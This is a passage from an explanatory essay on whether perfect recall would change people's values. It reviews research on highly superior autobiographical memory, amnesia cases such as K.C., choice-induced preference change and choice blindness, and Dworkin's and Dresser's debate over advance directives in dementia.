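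This reply shows that complete information need not make a decision worse, but people might still use the information badly, because perfect recall as defined here does not improve anyone's reasoning. Ruth might know that the old cook has gone and still crave the food she remembers. In Varey and Kahneman's experiment, people who could see a complete record of someone's discomfort still largely ignored how long it had lasted. Forgetting reduces the weight Ruth gives to old evidence without any effort or skill on her part. If she remembered everything, she would have to discount that evidence herself each time she wanted lunch.

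## People who remember almost every day and people who remember none

Nobody remembers everything, but a few people can say what they did on almost any day in the past several decades, and a few others cannot remember a single event from their lives. If people's values depend heavily on the events they remember, both groups should have unusual values. Psychologists have studied the first group's memories closely but have hardly looked at their values. They know a little more about the second group's values, though only from a handful of patients.

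### Jill Price and the tests for HSAM

At 34, an American woman named Jill Price wrote to researchers in California about a memory that was "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described her in 2006 under the initials AJ. Given a date, she could say what day of the week it had been and what she had done. Psychologists now call this ability highly superior autobiographical memory, or HSAM. Talbot, Convertino and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of it in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (2024) and reported that researchers had identified almost a hundred more people since Price. Eight of the studies concern a single person, and some people took part in several of the others, so the evidence comes from fewer people than the totals suggest.

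The ability usually appears in late childhood. People with HSAM don't use the deliberate techniques of memory champions, and they remember dull days as well as important ones.

*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual tests. The first is a 30-question quiz about public events. Half the questions name an event, such as Jimmy Carter winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and ask for the date, while the other half give a date and ask for the event. Anyone who scores at least 50% goes on to a second test, in which a computer picks ten random dates since the person's fifteenth birthday. For each date, the person has to name the day of the week, a public event from within a month of it, and something they did that day. The pass mark is 65%.

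Ordinary people do extremely badly on these tests, so those who pass almost certainly have unusual memories. But the tests favor people who follow the news and care about dates, so someone who remembered every private conversation of her life but never read a newspaper would fail the first quiz.

### How close HSAM comes to perfect recall

LePort and colleagues asked 27 people with HSAM and 20 others what they had done on each day of the past week, and on the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier. A month later, without warning, they asked about the original week again. They counted the details that belonged to each day. "I took my brother to the dentist in the morning", for example, contains three.

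After a week, people with HSAM and the other participants remembered about equally well. After a month, people with HSAM gave about 18 more details per day than the others, and after ten years they still gave about 14 more. They did forget some things, giving about 15 fewer details per day after a month than after a week. But half of the other participants remembered too little after a month for the researchers to analyze what kind of details they gave.

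People with HSAM seem to take in about as much as anyone else and then keep far more of it. It is less certain that they take in the same amount, because participants had only two minutes per date and almost all of them had more to say about the past week than they could fit in. The researchers repeated the test without a time limit and again found no reliable difference, but with only five people in each group they could have missed a large one.

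If the conclusion is right, having HSAM is roughly like having an ordinary person's memory of last week, except that it never fades. People with HSAM still can't recall experiences that never entered memory. In one experiment that Talbot and colleagues describe, a researcher asked people about their lives and told them stories in return. When tested a week and a month later, people with HSAM were unusually good at remembering what they had said about themselves, but no better than others at remembering the researcher's stories. They are about average on most laboratory tests of memory, although they are better at matching names to faces.

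Even people with HSAM cannot always recall a given day. BB, a British man with HSAM, went through many dates and picked out 50 that he remembered and 50 that he did not. Three months later, he recalled something about only 43 of the days he had remembered, and about 15 of the days he had not. A person like BB might still form different preferences on different days because different memories came to mind, though presumably less often than Ruth does.

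Their memories can also be false. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) compared 20 people with HSAM and 38 others. In one task, participants saw lists of related words and later said which words they had seen. Both groups wrongly recognized about 70% of the related words that had not been on the lists. In another task, participants looked at photographs of two thefts and then read accounts that included six false details. People with HSAM later chose an average of 2.65 of the false details over the true ones, compared with 1.92 for the others. When the researchers mentioned footage of United Flight 93 crashing on September 11, 2001, 20% of people with HSAM and 29% of the others said they had seen it, although no such footage exists.

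Talbot and colleagues point out that some of these tests used neutral material such as single words, and that people with HSAM might resist false memories better when the events are from their own lives. What people with HSAM say about a date is correct about 97% of the time when researchers can check it. But nobody can check most of what they say about their private lives, and Patihis and colleagues show that people with very rich memories can still absorb false information.

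Their memory for feelings matters more to the question of preferences. In a study by Linda Levine and others, people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) predicted how emotional they would feel about an upcoming political election no more accurately than other people did. They were also no better at remembering how they had felt three weeks later, or after six months in a second study. In his doctoral dissertation, *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, Patihis likewise found that they were as inconsistent as anyone else about their emotions in the week after September 11.

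These results give reason to doubt that perfect recall would improve people's forecasts of their own feelings as much as Sidgwick and Sobel require. Most adults with HSAM could presumably recall several earlier elections in detail, but this didn't help them predict their reaction to the next one. Elections are unusual events, though, and the result might be different for holidays or dental treatment. HSAM resembles the version of perfect recall that restores events without accurately restoring the original feelings, so it is unclear whether HSAM would protect people from choosing the longer of two painful trials. None of the 20 studies in the review was designed to test this.

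### Who finds it a burden

Price's account suggests that perfect recall might make people miserable. She has told interviewers that she still reproaches herself for choices from many years ago and has not forgiven herself for a great deal. If everyone with HSAM felt this way, perfect recall would probably make people more cautious, or at least more anxious to avoid regret.

*Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports on DT, a 33-year-old Italian journalist who scored over 90% on both tests for HSAM. He says he controls what he recalls, and the researchers describe him as unburdened by his memory. They suspected that he was unusually good at inhibition, the ability to suppress irrelevant thoughts and impulses, but his results were ordinary when they gave him and 20 other men six tests of it. In one,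 he had to name the colors in which words were printed while ignoring the words, which named other colors.

This kind of study can miss quite large differences. In one part of a word-memory test, DT remembered 75% of the words and the 20 other men averaged about 49%, but the difference was not statistically significant. To compare one person with a small group, the researchers calculate t = (x − m)/(s√(1 + 1/n)), where x is the person's score, m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation, and n is its size. DT's score gives t = (75 − 48.75)/(18.5 × 1.025), or about 1.4. To be significant, t would have to be at least 1.73 even on the more lenient one-sided test, so DT would have needed about 82%. Only one of the six tests was mainly about memory, and on several of the others almost everyone scored close to the maximum.

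In a larger study, *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with HSAM can forget on purpose. They showed words one at a time to 12 people with HSAM and 30 others, and after each word told them whether to remember or forget it. Five minutes later, participants recognized 75% of the words they had tried to remember and 64% of those they had tried to forget. The two groups did about equally well, but several brain regions were more active in people with HSAM, and the researchers think these people may have to work harder to forget. However, being able to forget a word on request does not show that someone could put a humiliating memory out of mind.

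Neither study explains why Price suffers and DT doesn't. Price complains of memories that come uninvited, but Talbot and her colleagues say that no study has yet examined how often this happens to people with HSAM. The burden may also come from something that often accompanies HSAM. On a questionnaire about obsessive symptoms, 32 people with HSAM averaged 31.8, close to the 33.3 of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and far above the 10.1 of a healthy group (though LePort and colleagues' own comparison group scored 23.2). Price has had periods of depression and takes medication for anxiety, while DT and BB show no signs of any disorder. If a tendency to brood causes the distress, and perhaps also helps to preserve the memories, giving perfect recall to someone who doesn't brood might not make her feel as Price does.

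### The missing comparison

None of the 20 studies in the review set out to compare people with HSAM to other people on their values, regrets, willingness to forgive or everyday choices, and a search for later studies found none that did. This gap is surprising, because such a comparison is the most obvious way to find out whether remembering more changes what people care about.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) have roughly normal empathy, creativity and critical thinking, and report strong emotions about as often as others do. They tolerate ambiguity less well. In *Individual Differences and Correlates of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, Patihis (2016) found that they also become more absorbed in experiences and are more prone to fantasy. None of these traits is a value, although some could affect what a person enjoys. The results suggest that people with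 HSAM do not have radically different personalities, but two people with the same personality can still disagree about whether to forgive a relative or where to live.

Some indirect evidence about forgiveness comes from people with ordinary memories. In four studies with 1,479 participants, *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings* compared wrongs that people had forgiven with wrongs they had not. The forgiven wrongs felt less intense and less unpleasant, but people remembered them in just as much detail. So it seems people can forgive without forgetting, and perfect recall would not necessarily make them vengeful. However, forgiveness might be much harder if a memory brought back the original anger at full strength, since fading anger seems to be a large part of forgiving.

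Even a good comparison of values would be difficult to interpret. Researchers usually find people with HSAM when those people contact them, and people who are proud of their memories or troubled by them may be more likely to do so. Any difference in values might also come from obsessive tendencies rather than from memory. And because the ability usually appears in childhood, people with HSAM have formed their adult values while remembering nearly everything. Ruth formed hers while forgetting most of what happened to her. The question is what she would want if it all came back, and nobody with HSAM has been through that change.

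### What K.C. kept

Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., was 30 when he had a motorcycle accident near Toronto in 1981. It severely damaged his brain, including the hippocampus on both sides, which people need to remember events. He could no longer recall anything that had happened to him or form lasting memories of new events, but he still knew many facts about his life. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who studied him for years, reported that K.C. knew his parents had a summer cottage and where it was, but could not remember a single visit. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said his mind was blank.

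In a study published in 1993, Tulving asked K.C. to judge how well a list of adjectives described him. K.C. gave mostly the same answers when asked again, and his mother agreed with roughly three-quarters of them. The accident had made him quieter and less outgoing, and his answers matched his new personality. So he had learned what he was now like, even though he couldn't remember anything he had done since the accident.

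The psychologist Stanley Klein and his colleagues found something similar in D.B., a man in his late seventies who lost his memory for events after a cardiac arrest. D.B. and his daughter agreed on his character about as closely as healthy people his age and their children agreed on the parent's. But this self-knowledge can go out of date. Klein and his colleagues also described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose account of herself was consistent but matched who she had been before her illness.

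Knowing one's own character is different from valuing something, since a man can know that he is stubborn and wish he weren't. The English musician Clive Wearing, who lost almost all memory of events after a brain infection in 1985, comes closer to showing that a value can survive the loss of memory. His wife Deborah has written that he greeted her with overwhelming joy whenever she came into the room, often as though he had not seen her for years. He plainly loved her, though he could hardly have said what they had done together. He could also still play the piano.

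Kwan and colleagues (2012) asked K.C., who had amnesia, to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Although he could not imagine his own future, he was about as patient as healthy people. A later study by the same group found much the same in other people with amnesia. People therefore don't need to relive happy memories to be normally patient, even if Lempert was right that doing so makes young adults more patient.

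Imagining a particular future event, such as a holiday they could spend the money on, usually makes healthy people more patient. It is less clear whether this works for amnesic people. In 2015 Kwan and colleagues reported that prompts to imagine such events made some amnesic people more patient, even though they could barely imagine the events. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie found no such effect in their amnesic patients that same year. Both groups of patients were small, and their injuries differed, so either result could be misleading.

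The evidence on moral judgment is also divided. Craver and colleagues (2016) gave people with damage to the hippocampus standard moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Healthy people are usually less willing to approve of the harm when they vividly imagine doing it themselves. The amnesic people made moral judgments without difficulty, and vivid imagining made them less willing to approve of the harm too. But McCormick and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus rejected the harmful action more often than healthy people did. The patients in both studies had moral views and could apply them, so people don't work out their morality from scratch by recalling events. Still, McCormick's result suggests that losing the ability to picture events in detail may change some of people's moral judgments.

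### Why losing memories differs from gaining them

If people keep their values after losing every memory of the events that shaped them, they must store those values partly in some other form, perhaps as general knowledge, habits or emotional responses. Some experiments also suggest that people with amnesia come to prefer things they chose, even when they can't remember choosing them. If forgotten events still influence what people value, perfect recall would have less to change. For example, a man who was bitten by a dog may already be wary of dogs because of the bite, even though he has forgotten it.

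The evidence for this inference is weaker than it appears, because researchers mostly compared amnesic people with healthy people rather than with their own earlier selves. Nobody measured K.C.'s patience before his accident. DT's results show that one person can differ considerably from a group's average and still count as normal, so K.C. might have become much more or less patient than he used to be. His personality certainly changed, and his injuries were too widespread to tell how much of the change came from losing his memories. His case shows that a person can have fairly ordinary preferences without any memories of events, but not that his preferences stayed the same.

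One of Klein's patients allows a better comparison. W.J., a college student, lost her memory of the previous six or seven months after a blow to the head and recovered it within about a month. Klein and colleagues (1996) asked her to describe what she had been like at college, first when she could remember almost none of it and again when her memories had returned. Her two descriptions agreed about as well as those of students with no memory loss, so getting her memories back did not noticeably change her view of herself. This is the closest anyone has come to testing what happens when forgotten events return, but W.J. regained only a few months, which she had remembered until the accident. The study also asked about her personality traits rather than what she wanted.

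Even if losing memories never changed anyone's values, gaining them still might. Suppose a shop's account book shows that it has taken $9,300 this year. Burning the receipts wouldn't change that total, but if the owner finds a box of old receipts and checks them against the book, she may discover that someone entered $500 twice or left out a week in March. Similarly, a person may still like something after forgetting the experiences that led them to like it, and may be able to discover that the liking was a mistake only if those memories return.

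How much perfect recall would change what a person values depends on how well they had summed up their experiences. People who judge a painful episode by its worst and last moments ignore most of what they felt. If they forgot the episode entirely, they might keep the same mistaken aversion, whereas a complete record would give them a chance to correct it.

Millgram's car salesman shows the same asymmetry. Researchers who removed his memory of how he came to like the useless extras would find his preference stable, and would have no evidence that remembering could undermine it.

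K.C. had 30 years to form his values before he lost his memories, so we can learn little from his case about whether he could have formed them without remembering events. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life and who remembered very little of their daily lives. They still attended ordinary schools and learned to read, write and understand a good deal about the world. This suggests that people can acquire a lot of knowledge without lasting memories of learning it. People might acquire values in the same way, but the study measured knowledge and language, not what the three cared about.

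A person who regained their memories could also check their beliefs about themselves against what they remembered, which K.C. could not do. If K.C. had been bored every summer at his parents' cottage but had come to think of himself as someone who loved it there, he could not have discovered the mistake from his own memory. Ruth could go back over all 21 of her days at the lake and find out in an afternoon whether she had made a similar mistake.

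## Remembering one's own past choices, opinions and misdeeds

People forget many of their decisions, views they once argued for, and some of the harm they did. With perfect recall, they would remember all of this, which could affect their preferences in two opposite ways. Someone who remembers exactly what she has said and done might feel bound by it, or she might notice how often she has changed her mind and find it easier to change it again. Psychologists have tested small parts of both predictions, mostly with art prints, holiday destinations and opinion surveys.

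### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household appliances. As payment, each woman could take home one of two appliances that she had rated almost equally. When the women rated all eight again, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change, which means liking an option more because one chose it, or less because one rejected it. They measure it by the spread, the rise in the chosen option's rating plus the fall in the rejected option's rating.

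The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their attitudes. The rejected appliance had some good points, so a woman could feel better about her decision by thinking less of that appliance. A rival explanation is that people work out what they like partly by observing what they do. Both explanations seem to require that people remember the choice.

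In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) studied 12 amnesic patients and 12 other people of about the same age. Participants ranked 15 art prints, then chose between a pair made up of their 4th and 10th favorites and a pair made up of their 6th and 12th. A few minutes later they ranked all 15 again. The chosen and rejected pairs had moved apart by 2.33 places among the patients and by 1.98 among the others, while prints from a set not used in any choice hardly moved.

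When participants recognized a print from the choice, the researchers asked whether they had chosen or rejected it. The healthy participants were right 91% of the time, while the patients were right 44% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Lieberman and colleagues compared the patients to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. They suggested that the fox might still dislike the grapes after forgetting that he couldn't reach them.

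If they are right, choices are among the forgotten events that already shape what people like.

### A spread without any change of mind

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this kind of experiment can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are slightly inaccurate and a choice gives the researchers extra information about what the person liked all along.

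Suppose Ruth's rating of a print is always one point above or below how much she really likes it, with equal probability. Her true liking is 7 for one print and 5 for another, but she happens to rate both at 6. When she has to choose, she takes the one she likes more. When she rates them again, she gives the first print a 7 and the second a 5 on average. The chosen print's rating has risen by 1 and the rejected print's has fallen by 1, an average spread of 2, although she likes both exactly as much as before. If she chose the wrong print one time in five, the average spread would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. It would be zero only if she were equally likely to choose either print.

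Chen and Risen tested for this by moving the choice to the end. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking, and their average spread was 2.20. The other half chose after it, so their choice could not have caused their spread, but it still averaged 1.75, which was not reliably different. In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

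*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) identifies an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of their argument. However, the students' results don't depend on the proof and are hard to explain in any other way.

The criticism is especially damaging to the amnesia study. Izuma and Murayama (2013) point out in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that people who choose after both ratings have no choice to remember during the second one, yet their ratings of the chosen and rejected items still spread apart. Amnesic patients could show the same spread for the same reason, without coming to like anything more or less.

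Choosing does seem to have some effect on preferences. Izuma and Murayama combined the four studies that had corrected for the problem and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* and found an effect of 0.40.

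The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave people choices between lotteries that paid real money. In the first eight choices, one lottery was obviously better, so the researchers could decide in advance which one people would take. Each person then made eight choices between a lottery from the first round and a new one. People who had chosen the familiar lotteries in the first round picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them. The analysis covered 586 people, enough to detect a fairly small effect. But the first-round choices may have been too easy to produce the effect, because people don't need to justify turning down a lottery that is plainly worse. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes the effect as particularly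 strong when a choice is difficult.

### When people remember the choice

In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014), 48 people rated 120 holiday destinations from 1 to 8, chose between pairs that they had rated highly and about equally, and then rated all the destinations again. During the second rating, half of the participants saw a reminder with each destination, such as "you chose it", which the researchers told them to ignore. The researchers measured how much the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected destinations widened. They then subtracted the widening for pairs that people chose between only after the second rating, since those choices could not have caused it. After this correction, the gap widened by 0.64 points with reminders and 0.25 without. Those who had seen no reminders took a surprise memory test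 at the end, and their ratings showed widening beyond the baseline only for pairs where they correctly remembered which destination they had chosen.

Some of the same researchers returned to amnesia in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017). They first repeated the result with 20 healthy young people, whose left hippocampus was more active during the second rating when they rated destinations from a choice they remembered. They then tested 12 patients with failing memories caused by degenerative disease and a matched group of healthy people. The patients had a large spread overall, as in the earlier amnesia study, but for choices they had forgotten it was no larger than for pairs they had not yet chosen between.

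The patients remembered only 26.8% of their choices, when guessing would have given 25%, so many of the choices that counted as remembered were probably lucky guesses. Chammat and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter definition, which also required the patients to feel that they remembered, and got the same result. These patients had milder memory problems than most people with amnesia, so the study doesn't rule out some effect of forgotten choices in severe cases. But with the earlier result in doubt, there is little reason left to believe in one. (The evidence that people like K.C. keep their values doesn't depend on this.)

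Sorting choices by whether people remember them can also mislead, because people who have forgotten a choice may guess that they chose whatever they like more now. If their ratings of the options have moved apart for some reason other than remembering the choice, they will often guess correctly, and the researchers will count the choice as remembered. The comparison with later choices partly solves this problem. Reminding people of their choices avoids it, because the researchers supply the memory, although participants might take a reminder as a hint about how to answer.

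The same doubt affects *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* (Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett, 2018). Students chose which of two abstract paintings was more beautiful, then chose between the same two again after seeing several others. Those who later misidentified their first choice were generally more likely to have reversed it. Forgetting may have left them free to change their minds, or they may equally have changed their minds first and then assumed they had always preferred their new choice.

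Infants are harder to fit into this account. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments on choice-induced preference with 189 infants who could not yet talk, and concludes that infants come to dislike what they didn't choose. If so, they are unlikely to do it by thinking back over their decisions.

Most of the evidence for adults still suggests that remembering a choice strengthens the preference for the chosen option. However, a reminder such as "you chose it" restores very little of what perfect recall would. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who sees a shampoo she remembers buying, assumes she had a good reason, and buys it again. She has forgotten that she was in a hurry, or that the shampoo was part of a promotion. If she remembered everything, she would know how weak her reason had been. She would also remember how well the shampoo had worked, so she wouldn't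 need to infer anything from having bought it.

With perfect recall, people would also remember the merits of the options they rejected. According to *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, people remember the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they turned down better than the reverse. Suppose Ruth once chose an apartment with a balcony over a quieter one, and after ten years remembers the quieter one mainly for its dark kitchen. With perfect recall, she would also remember how much she had liked the quiet, and might wonder whether she had chosen well. Remembering only that she chose the apartment with the balcony might instead strengthen her preference for it.

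### Opinions people forget they held

In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment on high school students' opinions about busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. The students first gave their views in a questionnaire. Some later discussed busing in small groups, where someone working for the researchers argued skillfully against their position. Most of the students in these groups changed their views considerably.

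The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned them that they would check. Students who had not been in a discussion recalled their answers quite accurately. Those who had changed their minds remembered their original views as much closer to their new ones than they had been. On average, students in this group who had originally supported busing remembered having opposed it. Hardly any thought the discussion had changed their position.

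The political scientist Gregory Markus found much the same thing over a longer period. His 1986 study used a survey of Americans who were high school seniors in 1965, and of their parents. In 1982 they gave their opinions on issues such as the rights of accused criminals and the legal status of marijuana, and tried to recall what they had said in 1973. On most issues, their 1982 opinions were a better predictor of what they recalled than their actual 1973 answers were.

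People also sometimes exaggerate how much they have changed. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students whose study skills course did not improve their grades. Afterward, the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which allowed them to believe that the course had worked. Ross later argued that people reconstruct their past from their present and their assumptions about whether they are likely to have changed. They usually assume that their political opinions have stayed the same and that a course has taught them something.

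Perfect recall would correct both mistakes. A man who thinks he has always supported harsh sentences might discover that he opposed them until a burglary in 1994. His present view might still be right, since the burglary may have taught him something, but he could no longer treat it as a permanent part of his character. He might also be more patient with people who hold his old view. He might become more willing to reconsider, but that is only a guess, because neither Markus nor Goethals and Reckman showed people their old answers and asked them to decide again.

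### Answers people never gave

Other researchers have shown people false records of their own answers. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* mentions an experiment in which people chose their favorite jam, and researchers secretly swapped the jams before asking them to explain the choice. Many people don't notice such a swap and defend a choice they did not make, which psychologists call choice blindness. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) did the same with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a paper survey and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had responded to them. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals, and many gave reasons for a position opposite to their own.

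Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether the false record would affect later opinions. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, they secretly altered some of people's answers to political questions. People corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they answered the same questions again, later in the session and a week afterward, they had moved toward the positions falsely attributed to them. They moved considerably further if the researchers had also asked them to argue for the false answers.

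Chammat and colleagues describe a similar result, in which people came to prefer a photographed face after researchers tricked them into thinking they had chosen it. They suspect this happens only if people remember the false information, but nobody had tested that.

These experiments are better evidence of causation than the studies that sort choices by whether people remember them. The researchers chose the false answer, and it was the opposite of what the person had said, so it can't have revealed what the person really thought. People's beliefs about their own past opinions can therefore change what they think now.

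Perfect recall would protect people from such tricks, since they would remember their real answers. But a true memory of an old opinion should pull people toward that opinion, just as a false memory does. The pull may be weaker for someone who remembers everything. People in these experiments had to invent reasons for the altered answers, and inventing them seems to have caused much of the pull. Someone who remembered her real reasons could reexamine them and might find them poor.

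### Selfish and dishonest acts

People also have a motive to misremember their own behavior. Ryan Carlson and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 3,190 participants, who divided money between themselves and strangers and later tried to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. The error occurred mainly among people who had given less than they themselves considered fair. It disappeared when people didn't feel responsible for the unfair division.

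Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino (2016) made a broader claim, based on nine studies with 2,109 participants. They reported that memories of one's own unethical acts become less clear and vivid over time than other memories, which they called "unethical amnesia", and that people are more likely to be dishonest again as a result. Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a memory can be faint without being inaccurate. Only one of the nine studies had measured accuracy, and it concerned imagined cheating. Stanley's team could not reproduce its result in any of three studies with almost 700 participants. A Harvard investigation also concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. The claim about selfish acts is therefore much better supported than the claim about dishonest ones.

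If Carlson and colleagues are right, perfect recall would show many people that they have been less fair than they believed. They could respond by behaving better, or they could decide that their standard of fairness had been too demanding. In the second case, the memory would change what they value but not how they behave.

In a small experiment published in 1994, Jeff Stone and colleagues asked some students to record a talk encouraging others to use condoms and then to recall times they had failed to use them. When later given the chance, these students were more likely to buy condoms than students who had only given the talk or only recalled their failures. Remembering a lapse seems to have had the most effect on people who had just committed to a standard. Jennifer Jordan and colleagues (2011) similarly found that people who recalled doing something immoral cheated less afterward than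 people who recalled doing something moral.

In a well-known 2006 paper, Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported that recalling an unethical act makes people want to wash, and that they are less willing to help someone after cleaning their hands. Several teams have since failed to reproduce results from that paper.

How people respond to remembering a good or bad act may depend on how long ago they did it. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz (2012) found that people who recalled a recent act tended to compensate for it, so those who remembered doing wrong were more helpful than those who remembered doing good. People who recalled an act from the distant past tended to behave consistently with it, so those who remembered doing good were more helpful. A further experiment suggested that the difference comes from how concretely people think about what they did. If so, perfect recall might make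 an old betrayal as concrete as one from last week, and lead people to try to make up for it rather than accept it as part of who they are.

None of these studies involved many wrongs at once. Someone can apologize for a single lie she remembers, but might not know where to begin if she remembered every lie she had ever told. Jill Price has long reproached herself, and does not seem to have found that remembering her mistakes lets her put them right.

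### Loyalty to the past, or freedom from it

The reminders and the altered surveys favor the prediction that an exact record would keep people consistent with their past. The evidence that it would make them more flexible is less direct. People underestimate how much their opinions have changed, so an accurate record would surprise them, but researchers have not shown that the surprise has that effect.

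How strongly a remembered choice influences people may also depend on whether they want to be consistent. Hagège, Chammat and colleagues (2018), in *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance*, asked 73 people to rate and choose between holiday destinations. Before the second rating, an assistant called the experimenter out of the room and left invented quotations on the computer screen for three minutes. Some people saw praise for consistency, others saw praise for contradiction, such as "Intelligence stems from contradiction", attributed to Socrates, and the rest saw remarks about music and poetry. Remembered choices had their usual effect on people who had read about music or consistency, but not on those who had read praise for contradiction.

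Each group had fewer than 30 people, and three minutes of quotations probably wouldn't change anyone's outlook for long. Still, the result suggests that remembering past choices may not by itself make people stick to them. Someone who thinks changing one's mind is a sign of intelligence could remember every choice she ever made and feel no duty to repeat any of them.

A complete record would also contain contradictions, whereas people in most of these experiments had only one earlier choice or answer to be consistent with. Nora remembers arguing at 25 that nothing mattered more than faith, and at 35 that hers had been a mistake. She can't be loyal to both opinions, so she can't decide what to think at 50 just by trying to be consistent. Hagège and colleagues found a hint of this problem. People who had read praise for consistency and remembered it well stayed closer to their first ratings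 of the destinations they had chosen, and moved less in the direction of their choices. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that these people were trying to be consistent with their first rating instead of their choice.

Most of the experiments also cover less than an hour of a person's life. Salti reminded participants of choices they had made earlier in the same session, when they had the same values and much the same information. Markus covered nine years but tested only what people could recall. People with HSAM could show whether being able to date each past change of mind makes the next one easier, but nobody seems to have asked them. A reminder of a choice Nora made at 20 might affect her differently from a reminder of one she made the same afternoon. She knows what she believed at 20 and no longer believes it, so she might give that choice no more weight than a stranger's.

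## Forgotten wishes and the person with dementia

Someone with advanced dementia cannot decide for herself, as Nora can, how much a choice she made at 20 still matters. Relatives and doctors have to choose between the wishes she had before her illness and the ones she has now, and sometimes that choice determines whether she lives.

### Margo's directive

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman named Margo. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) recounts that she has Alzheimer's disease and "serious and permanent dementia". Years earlier, while fully competent, she signed an advance directive, a document stating how others should treat her if she could no longer decide for herself. She now enjoys her days and has expressed no wish to die. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* quotes a description of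 her as "carefree, always cheerful". Suppose her directive refuses all life-prolonging treatment, and she catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argued that autonomy, the right of competent adults to run their own lives, matters because it allows people to shape their lives by their own values. He rejected the explanation that people have this right because they usually know best what is good for them, since we also let people act against what they themselves take to be their interests, as many smokers do. Under that explanation, Margo's directive would carry little weight, because she wrote it about a condition she had never been in. Margo can no longer shape her life by her own values, so in Dworkin's view she no longer has a right to make choices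 that harm her. But when she signed the directive, she was deciding what kind of life she wanted to have led, and he thought others should still respect that decision.

Dworkin tested this idea with the hypothetical case of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he later needs blood to survive and begs for it while competent, Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone is confident that he will be appalled the next day. If an accident has left him temporarily deranged when he begs, Dworkin would withhold it. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin's explanation is that only a competent person can cancel an earlier decision. On this view, Margo's earlier decision still applies because she never canceled it while she was competent.

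The example may support his conclusion about Margo less than he thought. The Witness, if given blood, will recover his senses and have to live with having had the transfusion, while Margo will never recover enough to be appalled at having taken antibiotics.

Dworkin admitted that his argument has harsh consequences. Even if a patient like Margo pleaded for treatment, respect for her autonomy would require her doctors to refuse. He allowed that they might have other good reasons to treat her, such as humanity, but held that treating her would still violate her autonomy.

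Dworkin also thought that treating Margo would be against her interests, however happy she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests, which concern how life feels, and critical interests, which concern whether the things a person values become real. Experiential interests end when the enjoyment does, so a woman who loved dolls at five gains nothing from them at fifty if she no longer enjoys them. Critical interests can last longer. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, his friends can preserve it for his sake even after he dies. On Dworkin's view, Margo likewise still has an interest in avoiding what she once saw as the indignity of dementia, although she no longer understands it.

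### What she can still enjoy and value

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future. In a 1986 article quoted in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024), she argued that patients' interests depend on their present capacities, and that it makes no sense to claim that privacy or dignity affects the well-being of many people with severe impairments. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She also observed that people may be wrong about what living with dementia will be like.

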